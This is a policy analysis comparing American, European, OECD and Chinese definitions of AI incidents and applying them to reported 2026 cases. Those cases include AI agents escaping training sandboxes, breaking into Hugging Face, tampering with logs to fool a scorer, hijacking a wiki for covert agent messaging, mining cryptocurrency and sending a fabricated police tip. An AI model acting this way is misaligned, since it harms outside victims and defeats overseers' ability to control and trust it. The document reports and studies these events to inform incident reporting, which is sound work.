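The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Its definitions impose no duties. The OECD compiles its monitor of incidents and hazards from news reports, so the monitor misses much of what happens in private tests, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out.

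China's internet regulator, the CAC, issued its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents on 11 September 2025, and they took effect that November. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society and the economy. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* calls this definition fairly narrow. But it covers a broad range of causes, which according to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) include human action, attacks, technical defects and natural disasters. An AI agent that wiped a hospital's database would therefore fall under the measures, even though they never mention AI.

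Chinese regulators grade incidents as general, relatively large, major or particularly major. The industry ministry's plan for data incidents uses the same four grades. Network operators must report incidents graded relatively large or above, such as one that exposes the personal information of more than a million citizens, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). For exposed personal information, the top grade starts at 100 million people. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists other incidents that receive the top grade, such as a critical infrastructure failure lasting more than six hours or illegal content that stays on a provincial government's homepage for six hours.

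These grades are easy to confuse in English because translators use "major" for different ones. CBL Translations calls the three reportable grades, from lowest to highest, "major", "critical" and "significantly critical". In the more usual translation, "major" is the middle grade.

The amount of harm that triggers a report also differs. If an agent copied the records of 1.2 million customers from a Chinese shopping site, the site would have to tell the regulator within hours. If a Californian developer's agent did the same to an American shop, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it unless somebody got hurt, the damage passed $1 billion or the agent had deceived its developer. The shop would still have duties under American data-breach laws, but its report would concern the lost data and might not mention the agent.

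In China, too, the duty to report an incident falls mainly on whoever runs the damaged network. A Shenzhen developer whose agent enters a foreign customer's server would probably not have to report it, even if the agent deleted files there.

TC260, the Chinese standards committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, published a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide divides incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades them by the importance of the service and its data, the business losses and the harm to society. The categories come from an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), so they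 were not designed for escaped AI agents.

The guide gives content a prominent place. Its recommended preparations include keeping lists of keywords, and Trivium China covered it under the title *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). If a chatbot produced banned political statements, that could count as an incident under the guide, but not under any of the American definitions. However, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that Chinese planners take AI emergencies seriously enough to class them with natural disasters.

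### A definition that starts with control

The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI). An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's limits on the task or ability to oversee it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

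The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The agencies' examples, which count even if they cause no damage, include an agent that moves machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes payments.

The agencies also define an "SI control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The table compares these definitions with the others. Because New York's law closely follows California's, the New York row lists mainly the differences.

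| Text and status | Harm needed? | Near misses | Tests and training | Intent or deception | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Not as a category | Count, except deception that a test was designed to provoke | Deception of the developer counts | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
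| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Large developer to a new state office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | No | Mostly excluded before release | Not needed | Developer to the European AI Office; for high-risk systems, to national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems |
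| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Usually; serious cyber breaches listed separately | Only as background to a report | Count | Not needed | Signatory to the European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
| OECD definitions, no legal force | For an incident, but not for a hazard | Count as hazards | Count | Not needed | No duty to report | None |
| China's 2025 measures, in force | Yes | No | No distinction | Not needed | Network operator to the internet regulator, and in some cases the police | 1, 2 or 4 hours |
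| TC260 guide, guidance only | Harm sets the grade | No known category | Covers services | Not a known grading factor | Service provider to the authorities | At once from Level 3 upwards |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, voluntary | No | Separate category | Main subject | Action must be uninstructed; deception not needed | Developer or tester to NIST and the NSA | No fixed deadline |

The level numbers in the TC260 guide could also cause confusion. The guide follows a Chinese standard in which Level 1 is the most serious. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* uses the phrase "Level 3 and above", which therefore means Levels 3, 2 and 1. On the international nuclear scale, level 7 is the most serious, so an official who gives only the number could give the other side the opposite impression of how serious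 an incident is.

### Behaviour that a test was meant to provoke

Developers often try to make a model misbehave in tests. They might tell it that another model will replace it tomorrow, leave it a way to prevent this, and see whether it lies about what it has done. If it lies, the test has worked. Without an exception for behaviour in tests, the developers who test hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report, and some would test less.

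California's exception is narrow. It covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose engineers give a model a hacking exercise, and it edits the logs to hide that it has left the exercise. The exception would not cover the edited logs, because the exercise was designed to test hacking rather than to elicit deception. The developer would have to report the event if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception does not apply to the other three kinds of incident, so a developer could still have to report an injury that its model caused during a test.

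Chinese rules handle tests differently because many of them apply when a company offers a service to the public. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that some obligations begin before launch, but even publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as providing a service. An agent still in the laboratory has no users and may never be released. The reporting measures would still apply if it damaged a Chinese network, but the laboratory would have no reason to report an escape that did no damage.

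This is a gap in the rules, and Chinese regulators are aware of the danger. On 1 September 2026, the CAC warned about frontier models getting round sandboxes. In July, TC260 had published a practice guide on the safe use of agents, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a guide to developing them. Zhao noted that neither guide is a mandatory standard.

### When the deadline starts

The Chinese deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but an operator can meet them without knowing why an incident happened. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report, bodies under the central government have two and everyone else has four. A hospital usually knows when its network is down, and if the cause or likely course of the incident is still unclear, it can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the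 end of the incident. Heavier penalties apply if a late or misleading report causes significant harm, and operators who respond and report properly may get a lighter penalty or none.

Before a developer in California can report an event, it also has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which may take days of reading an agent's logs. It has 15 days to report from when it discovers the incident. In New York, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

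Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on 1 March and, after an investigation, the developer concludes on 20 March that an agent caused a death. In New York, the reporting deadline would be 23 March. In California, it would be 16 March if the engineer's observation counts as the discovery, or 4 April if the developer's conclusion does. New York allows fewer days, but a developer there could gain weeks by delaying its conclusion.

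A reporting deadline helps only if someone notices the event. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*.

The reports also go to different places. Chinese reports go through the internet regulator, and serious ones reach the national level within hours. California's go to a state office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. New York's will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Federal reporting is limited to voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA and ordinary cybersecurity reporting to CISA. The federal government could therefore learn of an American incident after state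 regulators do.

SB 53 offers a way to fix this without a second set of paperwork. It lets California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. No such rule exists yet, and the Trump administration has been trying to replace state AI laws with a single federal approach.

### Fault, misuse or uninstructed act

A warehouse company that lets an agent order its stock might find one morning that $400,000 has gone to an unknown supplier. A programming error may have moved a decimal point, or an employee may have told the agent to pay a friend. The agent may have followed instructions hidden in the text of a website, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may have found a manager's password and used it to approve its own order, to keep the shelves full.

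The bank statement looks the same in all four cases. Under the October practices, only the case where the agent used the manager's password is clearly a control incident. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the operator or "any adversarial source" directed it, so prompt injection falls outside the definition. So does the behaviour of a model that someone has secretly sabotaged, or "backdoored", to respond to a hidden signal.

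Faults are also hard to distinguish from uninstructed acts, because a model that misreads an invoice does something nobody told it to do. A workable test is whether the agent stayed within its permissions. An agent that is allowed to spend up to $500,000 and pays ten times too much for a pallet of soap has made a mistake. If its limit is $50,000 and it finds a way around that limit, it has exceeded its authority, whatever the reason.

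A vague instruction can also make it unclear what a person has authorised. Suppose a manager tells the agent to get the order through "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the supplier's computer to move the order up the queue. The agent's developer could say that the manager had instructed it, but the manager could not have authorised a break-in because the computer belonged to someone else. A definition should therefore depend on what the person was entitled to permit as well as the words of the instruction. Similarly, the agencies include implicit limits in their definition because nobody can write down everything an agent must not do.

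Prompt injection is harder to classify, but there is a good reason to keep it separate from uninstructed acts. After an injection, the company has to find an attacker and block the route in, whereas after an uninstructed act it has to find out what the model tends to do and may need to retrain it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

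Writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the exclusion because the victim suffers the same damage whoever gave the order. He has a commercial interest in broader rules. A more practical objection is that the warehouse company cannot know on the first morning which of the four explanations is right. If its duty to report depends on the cause, it may have to finish the investigation before it knows whether it must report.

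The exclusion would also let a company avoid reporting a control incident by blaming the rival country. A Chinese company could claim that American intelligence had planted a hidden instruction, or an American company could blame Chinese hackers. The Chinese measures avoid this problem by accepting almost any cause. A common definition could do the same and leave the label "fault", "misuse", "uninstructed act" or "unknown" for a later report.

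Some events will not fit a single label. If engineers connect a test machine to the internet by mistake and tell the model that it is in an offline simulation, the model may attack a real company while treating the target as fictional. The engineers made an error, but nobody told the model to attack that company. The agencies' examples of a control incident include an agent that exploits a weakness created by human error, so the engineers' mistake would not rule out calling the attack a control incident.

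Other events are not the fault of any single system. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft European guidelines on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one incident at one moment. It gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the owners. If ten companies' agents together overloaded a payment network, each company could truthfully report that its own agent had stayed within its limits. The October definition allows for "one or more" agents, but requires them to have broken a limit.

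### Should near misses count?

A near miss is an event that almost became an incident, so its meaning depends on how an incident is defined. Under a harm-based law, the agent's ten minutes in the customer's server were a near miss, because the agent could have done damage but did not. Under the October practices, they were an incident, because the agent had already broken its limits. A near miss under those practices would be an attempt to leave the sandbox that the sandbox blocked. If the United States and China promised to report near misses without agreeing on a definition, one might report a few break-ins a year and the other thousands of blocked attempts.

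The argument for counting events that cause no harm is that serious accidents are rare, and engineers can learn from near misses without waiting for one. American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. AI testing has produced similar lessons. Eurasia Review reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026 but no resulting harm. By October, the institute had described extra network isolation and live monitoring. A register of only harmful events would leave out all ten runs.

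Whether an intrusion does damage may depend on luck, such as which server the agent reaches, but other developers need the same warning whether or not it does.

The main argument against counting near misses is their number. A developer that runs 50,000 agent tasks a day and blocks an improper action in one of every hundred would have 500 near misses a day, or more than 180,000 a year. Officials would stop reading the reports. A company with good monitoring would also find more near misses than a careless one, and so look more dangerous. Eurasia Review adds that small research teams may be unable to afford protected logs and careful reporting.

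Lawyers may add to the reluctance. National Law Review expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that companies must hand over in lawsuits. If an engineer writes "near miss" in an email, a future plaintiff could use it as evidence. California limits part of this risk by exempting incident reports from its public records law, but a court can still demand a company's own files.

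It is also hard to know how many incidents go undisclosed. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at four American companies between July and October, but estimates the real number at over 80 without explaining how it reached that figure. Without a common way to count incidents, neither number can show whether the problem is growing, since one company may report a night of related break-ins as a single incident and another may list each separately.

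The best compromise is to separate escapes from blocked attempts. An agent that gets past its last barrier should lead to an individual report, whether or not it does damage. Blocked attempts could go into a monthly count, with a short description of any new method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an association of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority about a qualifying event, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. By this distinction, most blocked attempts belong under information sharing.

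### The smallest workable definition

The existing texts already contain most of what a common definition would need. Four elements would be enough to identify an incident:

1. One or more general-purpose AI systems took an action during training, testing or use.
2. The action went beyond what the operator had permitted and was entitled to permit, or nobody can yet show that it did not.
3. The system entered an outside network or contacted an outside person without permission, defeated the controls meant to watch or stop it, or caused serious harm.
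4. The action was not simply the behaviour a test was designed to provoke, kept within the test.

The first element excludes a model that merely has a dangerous ability. The second replaces "uninstructed". Prompt injection would therefore count, because the operator never permitted the actions requested in the hidden text. A break-in would also count if a criminal ordered his own agent to commit it, because he had no right to permit it. The governments could leave ordinary cybercrime to the police by making crimes of this kind reportable only when they cause serious harm.

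The third element covers the ten minutes in the customer's server even if they caused no damage. It also covers a model stealing its own parameters, but not a person stealing them. The governments would need a separate clause for theft by people, which SB 53 includes only when someone gets hurt.

The fourth keeps the purpose of California's exception, but a developer that designed a test to provoke hacking could no longer use the exception if the agent attacked a real company.

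The definition excludes intent and the political content of a model's output. Eurasia Review proposes that reports separate observed behaviour from researchers' theories about what the agent intended, and that investigators not accept the agent's own explanation in place of logs. Beijing would find it harder to accept the exclusion of content, since harmful content is the first category in its own guide for AI services, but it could still use that category domestically.

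Each country could also keep its own reporting deadlines, as long as they ran from the first credible sign of an incident and both the victim and the developer or tester running the system had to report. A first report would need only the time, the system involved, what it did and whether it had stopped.

The hardest term to define is "serious harm". California's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, while a Chinese network operator must report the exposure of a million people's data even if nobody loses any money.

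## How would the incidents of 2026 be classified?

Developers had no clear legal duty to report most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026. Agents got into company servers, a government portal and an abandoned website, but there are no known deaths or injuries, and most legal definitions depend on harm. A definition based on control would cover these incidents, because in each case an agent did something its operator had not permitted.

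### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the best-documented case, and the first warning signs appeared two months earlier. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal server, according to OpenAI's August technical report. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity disabled the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made changes and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

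Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Their exercise tested their ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, and they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run its service. Around 1,200 agents found the message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

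The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. One agent put a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and a customer's program on the cloud service Modal. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

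Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion. The company reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alarm, and said so publicly on 21 July.

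*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results of a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another American safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had spent days working on ways to trick the program that scored the exercise, and had tried to tamper with logs as part of this. Mission Local reported that the investigators covered only 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Most of what is known about the events of May therefore comes from the company itself.

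### Incidents that took months to surface

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, while searching 50 petabytes of records for other incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI made contact. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, accepted that the company should have been much faster.

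OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and left about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage.

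Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

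Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in July, when 10 of its 122 test runs involved unauthorised real-world activity. The public learned of these runs because the institute chose to describe them.

### ROME and the shortage of Chinese reports

The clearest Chinese case comes from a research team affiliated with the technology company Alibaba. The team was training ROME, an agent with about 30 billion parameters, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. According to *Let It Flow*, the team's technical report from the end of December 2025, the engineers first suspected an ordinary security problem. They then compared the times of the alarms with the training records and found that the agent had set off the alarms.

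ROME diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks asked for this. The team described higher costs and possible legal and reputational trouble, but no outside victim. The incident took place in 2025, even though it usually appears in discussions of the 2026 cases.

Outsiders would probably not have discovered the mining, because the computers belonged to the developer's side. The team disclosed it voluntarily, in a long paper that is mostly about how to build such an agent. By contrast, the sandbox that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round in August belonged to the British institute, so a foreign government already knew about the incident.

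Few Chinese cases are public, possibly because Chinese developers have fewer agents capable of escaping or run fewer of the demanding hacking tests in which American agents escaped. They may also have had similar incidents without disclosing them, since Chinese rules give a laboratory little reason to report an escape that does no damage.

American companies' failure to disclose incidents has already proved to be weak evidence that none occurred. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. KQED warned that the silence of Meta, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers did not prove they had avoided such failures. Meta disclosed a similar escape soon afterwards, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the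 AI law it once fought*.

If a Chinese agent broke into a foreign company, the victim might also never learn where the attack came from. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but the public learned that they came from OpenAI because OpenAI investigated and said so. The public record is too thin to show that escaped agents are an American problem, as Chinese officials who count public cases could conclude, or that China hides its own cases, as American officials could conclude.

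### The definitions applied to six cases

The table applies four of the definitions to the incidents. A state official gave the California answer for the Hugging Face incident. All the other answers are unofficial readings of the texts. The last column assumes the affected network was in China, as ROME's was.

| Case | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | OECD "AI incident" | China's reporting measures |
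|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No: below the reporting threshold, according to the state | Yes: serious cybersecurity breach, though the AI Act itself may not apply | Yes: harm to another company's systems and data | Unclear: depends on the grade of the damage |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | No: no death or injury | Unclear: whether the breach was "serious" | Unclear: depends on what the files contained; at least a hazard | Unclear: depends on what the files contained |
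| OpenAI and the German wiki | No: no death or injury | Unclear: OpenAI filed a report, but there was no measurable harm | Unclear: whether taking over an abandoned site is harm | No: no known damage at a reportable grade |
| Anthropic and three companies | No: no death or injury | Unclear: whether the breaches were "serious" | Yes: malicious software ran on outside systems | Unclear: depends on the grade of the damage |
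| AI Security Institute's test runs | No: no injury, and the institute is not the developer | No: no serious harm or breach found | No: a hazard, because no harm followed | No: no harm found |
| ROME | No: model too small, and no injury | No: model too small | Unclear: the known losses were the developer's own | No: no known damage at a reportable grade |

### Hugging Face under American and European rules

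The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so only California's clause on deceiving the developer could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) split that clause into three conditions and found it uncertain whether the break-in met any of them.

The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The attempts to tamper with logs, which the investigators described in August, strengthen the case that this condition was met. But the agents seem to have been trying to fool the scoring program, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this was cheating on a test rather than evading the company's oversight.

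The second condition concerns the test setting. This setting probably does not exempt the incident, because OpenAI's hacking exercise was not designed to see whether agents would falsify logs or attack a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them.

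The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to satisfy. They pointed to the limited financial damage and the lack of injuries. OpenAI's report describes the agents' hacking abilities as a "critical shift in the security landscape", which gives some support to the opposite view. Those abilities are alarming, but the clause is about deception, so a regulator would have to explain how tampering with a test's logs made a catastrophe more likely.

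Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports for the state, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings about the logs, so his office may not have considered those findings. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

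California still has some information and some means of acting. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Such an assessment could discuss an escape, but it would not be an incident report, which is due within 15 days. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation into the break-in. Illinois and New York have both adopted California's definition, so the result would be the same if the company moved to either state.

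The event fits the European Code of Practice better, because no one has to decide whether the agents were deceptive. OpenAI has signed the whole code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Gaining administrator-level access to part of another company's systems and copying private code should count as serious.

The European Union's AI Act, the law behind the code, is less clear. Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties its reporting duty to market access. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking, so it could argue that the Act did not require a report on that model, however serious the break-in was.

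That argument does not cover everything that happened, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6. One agent using Sol ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another moved the rows from the private dataset into a public one. OpenAI might reply that the tested version lacked the safeguards of the version it sells. If the Commission accepted this, a developer could avoid the duty by switching off a released model's protections for a test, even though an escape is most dangerous when those protections are off.

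The Commission heard about the incident anyway. The Financial Express reported that, according to European officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before making them public. This notice was useful, but the companies decided what the officials needed to know. It also does not settle whether the companies had a legal duty to report.

### If Hugging Face had been in China

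If Hugging Face were a company in Hangzhou, the test setting would not matter, because China's measures concern damage to a network, not what the attacker was doing at the time. An ordinary company would have four hours to report the break-in if the damage reached the second-lowest of the four grades.

The known damage would probably fall into the lowest grade. Nobody has reported the exposure of a million people's personal information, a long failure of critical infrastructure, large financial losses or the theft of sensitive state data, any of which could raise the grade. The company would probably not have to tell the regulator, even though intruders had controlled some of its machines.

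Hugging Face could not have known this within four hours, however. When it published its account, several days after detecting the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agents had reached its partners' or customers' data. Chinese law probably would not require a company in the same position to report, but a cautious company would probably do so early to avoid the penalties for a late report.

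That report would contain no explanation from OpenAI, which would have no duty under the Chinese measures. Hugging Face could describe thousands of automated actions but not identify the model behind them, though its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. If investigators in Hangzhou had found that name on 14 July, their main suspect would have been an American company, and they would have had no explanation from it until 20 July at the earliest. For almost a week, they could reasonably have believed that Americans were deliberately attacking a Chinese company.

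OpenAI's duties in California would be the same if the victim were Chinese, because the deception clause concerns the developer and its model. The five-day deadline under the European code would also still apply. But neither text would require OpenAI to tell the company in Hangzhou or the Chinese government, so authorities in California or the EU could receive a report while the victim was still trying to identify its attacker.

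### Where the definitions disagree

No mandatory rule in the table covers the British test runs or the ROME case. The OECD would classify the British runs as hazards and ROME as at least a hazard, but this does not require anyone to report them. The mandatory rules probably don't cover the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police either. The model did not have to break into anything to send it, so the European code's provision on cybersecurity breaches does not apply, and some wasted police time would hardly count as serious harm.

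What counts as harm causes the most disagreement. In the Medicare portal case, an American official and a Chinese official could agree about every action the agent took and still disagree about whether to call it an incident. If entering a system without permission is harmful in itself, the agent caused an incident as soon as it reached the non-public files. If harm requires something more, investigators need to know what the files contained and what the agent did with them. Unpublished totals for hospital visits might matter little, but files that could identify patients would matter a great deal.

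The German wiki incident raises the same problem, though it did even less damage. TNW reported that Europe has no obvious reporting deadline for cases where a model does something unintended without concrete consequences. OpenAI sent the Commission a report anyway, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, and nobody has publicly explained which duty it was meant to fulfil. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases, although those worried about lawsuits may still hesitate.

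California's law would not cover ROME, because the team trained it with far too little computing power. In an agreement between governments, a similarly narrow scope would keep thousands of ordinary software problems off an emergency line. But ROME shows that a model well below the frontier can go beyond the limits of its task, and a small agent connected to a bank's payment system could do more damage than a large one in a sandbox. An agent's actions and access are therefore better criteria for including an incident than the computing power used to train it.

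Some of the disagreement is about how soon developers should report an incident. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach in August and told Australia on 10 September, at least ten days later. The European code allows five days for reporting a serious breach to the European AI Office. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to hear as soon as the company knows. A short first warning, followed by the analysis, would satisfy both. None of the four definitions in the table comes with a duty for developers to warn the organisation whose systems their agent entered.

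*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the American guidance issued in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, would classify the six cases more consistently because it does not require an incident to have caused harm. The Hugging Face, Medicare portal and wiki cases would qualify because the agents went beyond what OpenAI had told them to do. The Anthropic case would qualify despite the configuration mistake. The AI Security Institute's runs and ROME would also qualify if the agents' actions were "significant", a word the guidance leaves to judgement.

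The difference would have mattered most in May. A harm-based rule would date the Hugging Face incident from July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Under the October definition, OpenAI had a control incident on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack, when agents reached the internet against OpenAI's rules. A failed attempt to get internet access on 8 May would have been a near miss. If the practices had existed then and been binding, OpenAI would have had reason to notify the government in the spring, and someone outside the company could have asked whether the evaluations should continue.

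A government official who received that report in May might not have understood its importance. The agents had mostly been looking for files they needed to finish their tasks, and in one early note an agent asked whether another agent could upload a missing file. OpenAI's own staff did not stop the evaluation after the alarm in June, and the company now accepts that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Still, an outside reviewer with reports from several developers might have seen a pattern in what each company took for an isolated oddity.

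Companies have begun to voluntarily disclose more of these harmless-looking cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Arnold and Llerena would go further and base mandatory reports on what officials could learn from an event, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. This would cover ROME and the early signs at OpenAI, but a company that had predicted an escape could argue that the escape was expected and taught the company nothing new.

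A control-based definition would put ROME's mining and the attack on Hugging Face in the same category, although the mining raised a company's computing bill and the attack gave intruders access to another company's private code. The American agencies recognise that incidents differ in severity, but have left a common scoring system for later. The United States and China would eventually need one that accounts for harm. They would still argue about how serious an incident was, but only after both governments had heard about it.

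## When should one government warn the other?

Neither government has said which AI incidents would lead it to warn the other. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also left out who would staff the incident channel and what either side should do after an alert. The published accounts of the meeting do not include these details.

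Descriptions of what the channel would cover also differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the notices under discussion in September could include warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world and about anything an autonomous system did that the other country might mistake for an attack. In November, Bessent spoke of each government reporting serious incidents involving its own models. If American investigators found a criminal in Brazil using a Chinese model to attack a bank in Shanghai, Washington would have no duty to report it under the November description, because the model is Chinese.

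### Who would answer the call

Bessent leads US relations with China and has worked on the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both are senior economic officials with many other duties, so other staff would have to be available around the clock to handle warnings.

The Geneva talks of 2024 are a poor guide to who should handle a warning. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign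 policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries played only supporting roles. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

A mismatch like this could be dangerous during an incident. If an American engineer calls a Chinese diplomat to explain which stolen password an AI agent is using, the diplomat has to find a colleague who can block that password while the agent is still active.

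Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff. He suggested placing them in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. The agencies that already receive reports have drawbacks. American developers can report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA, but Beijing would be unlikely to send details of a Chinese security failure to an American spy agency. China's internet regulator, the CAC, is also its censor, and Washington might worry about who else there would read its messages.

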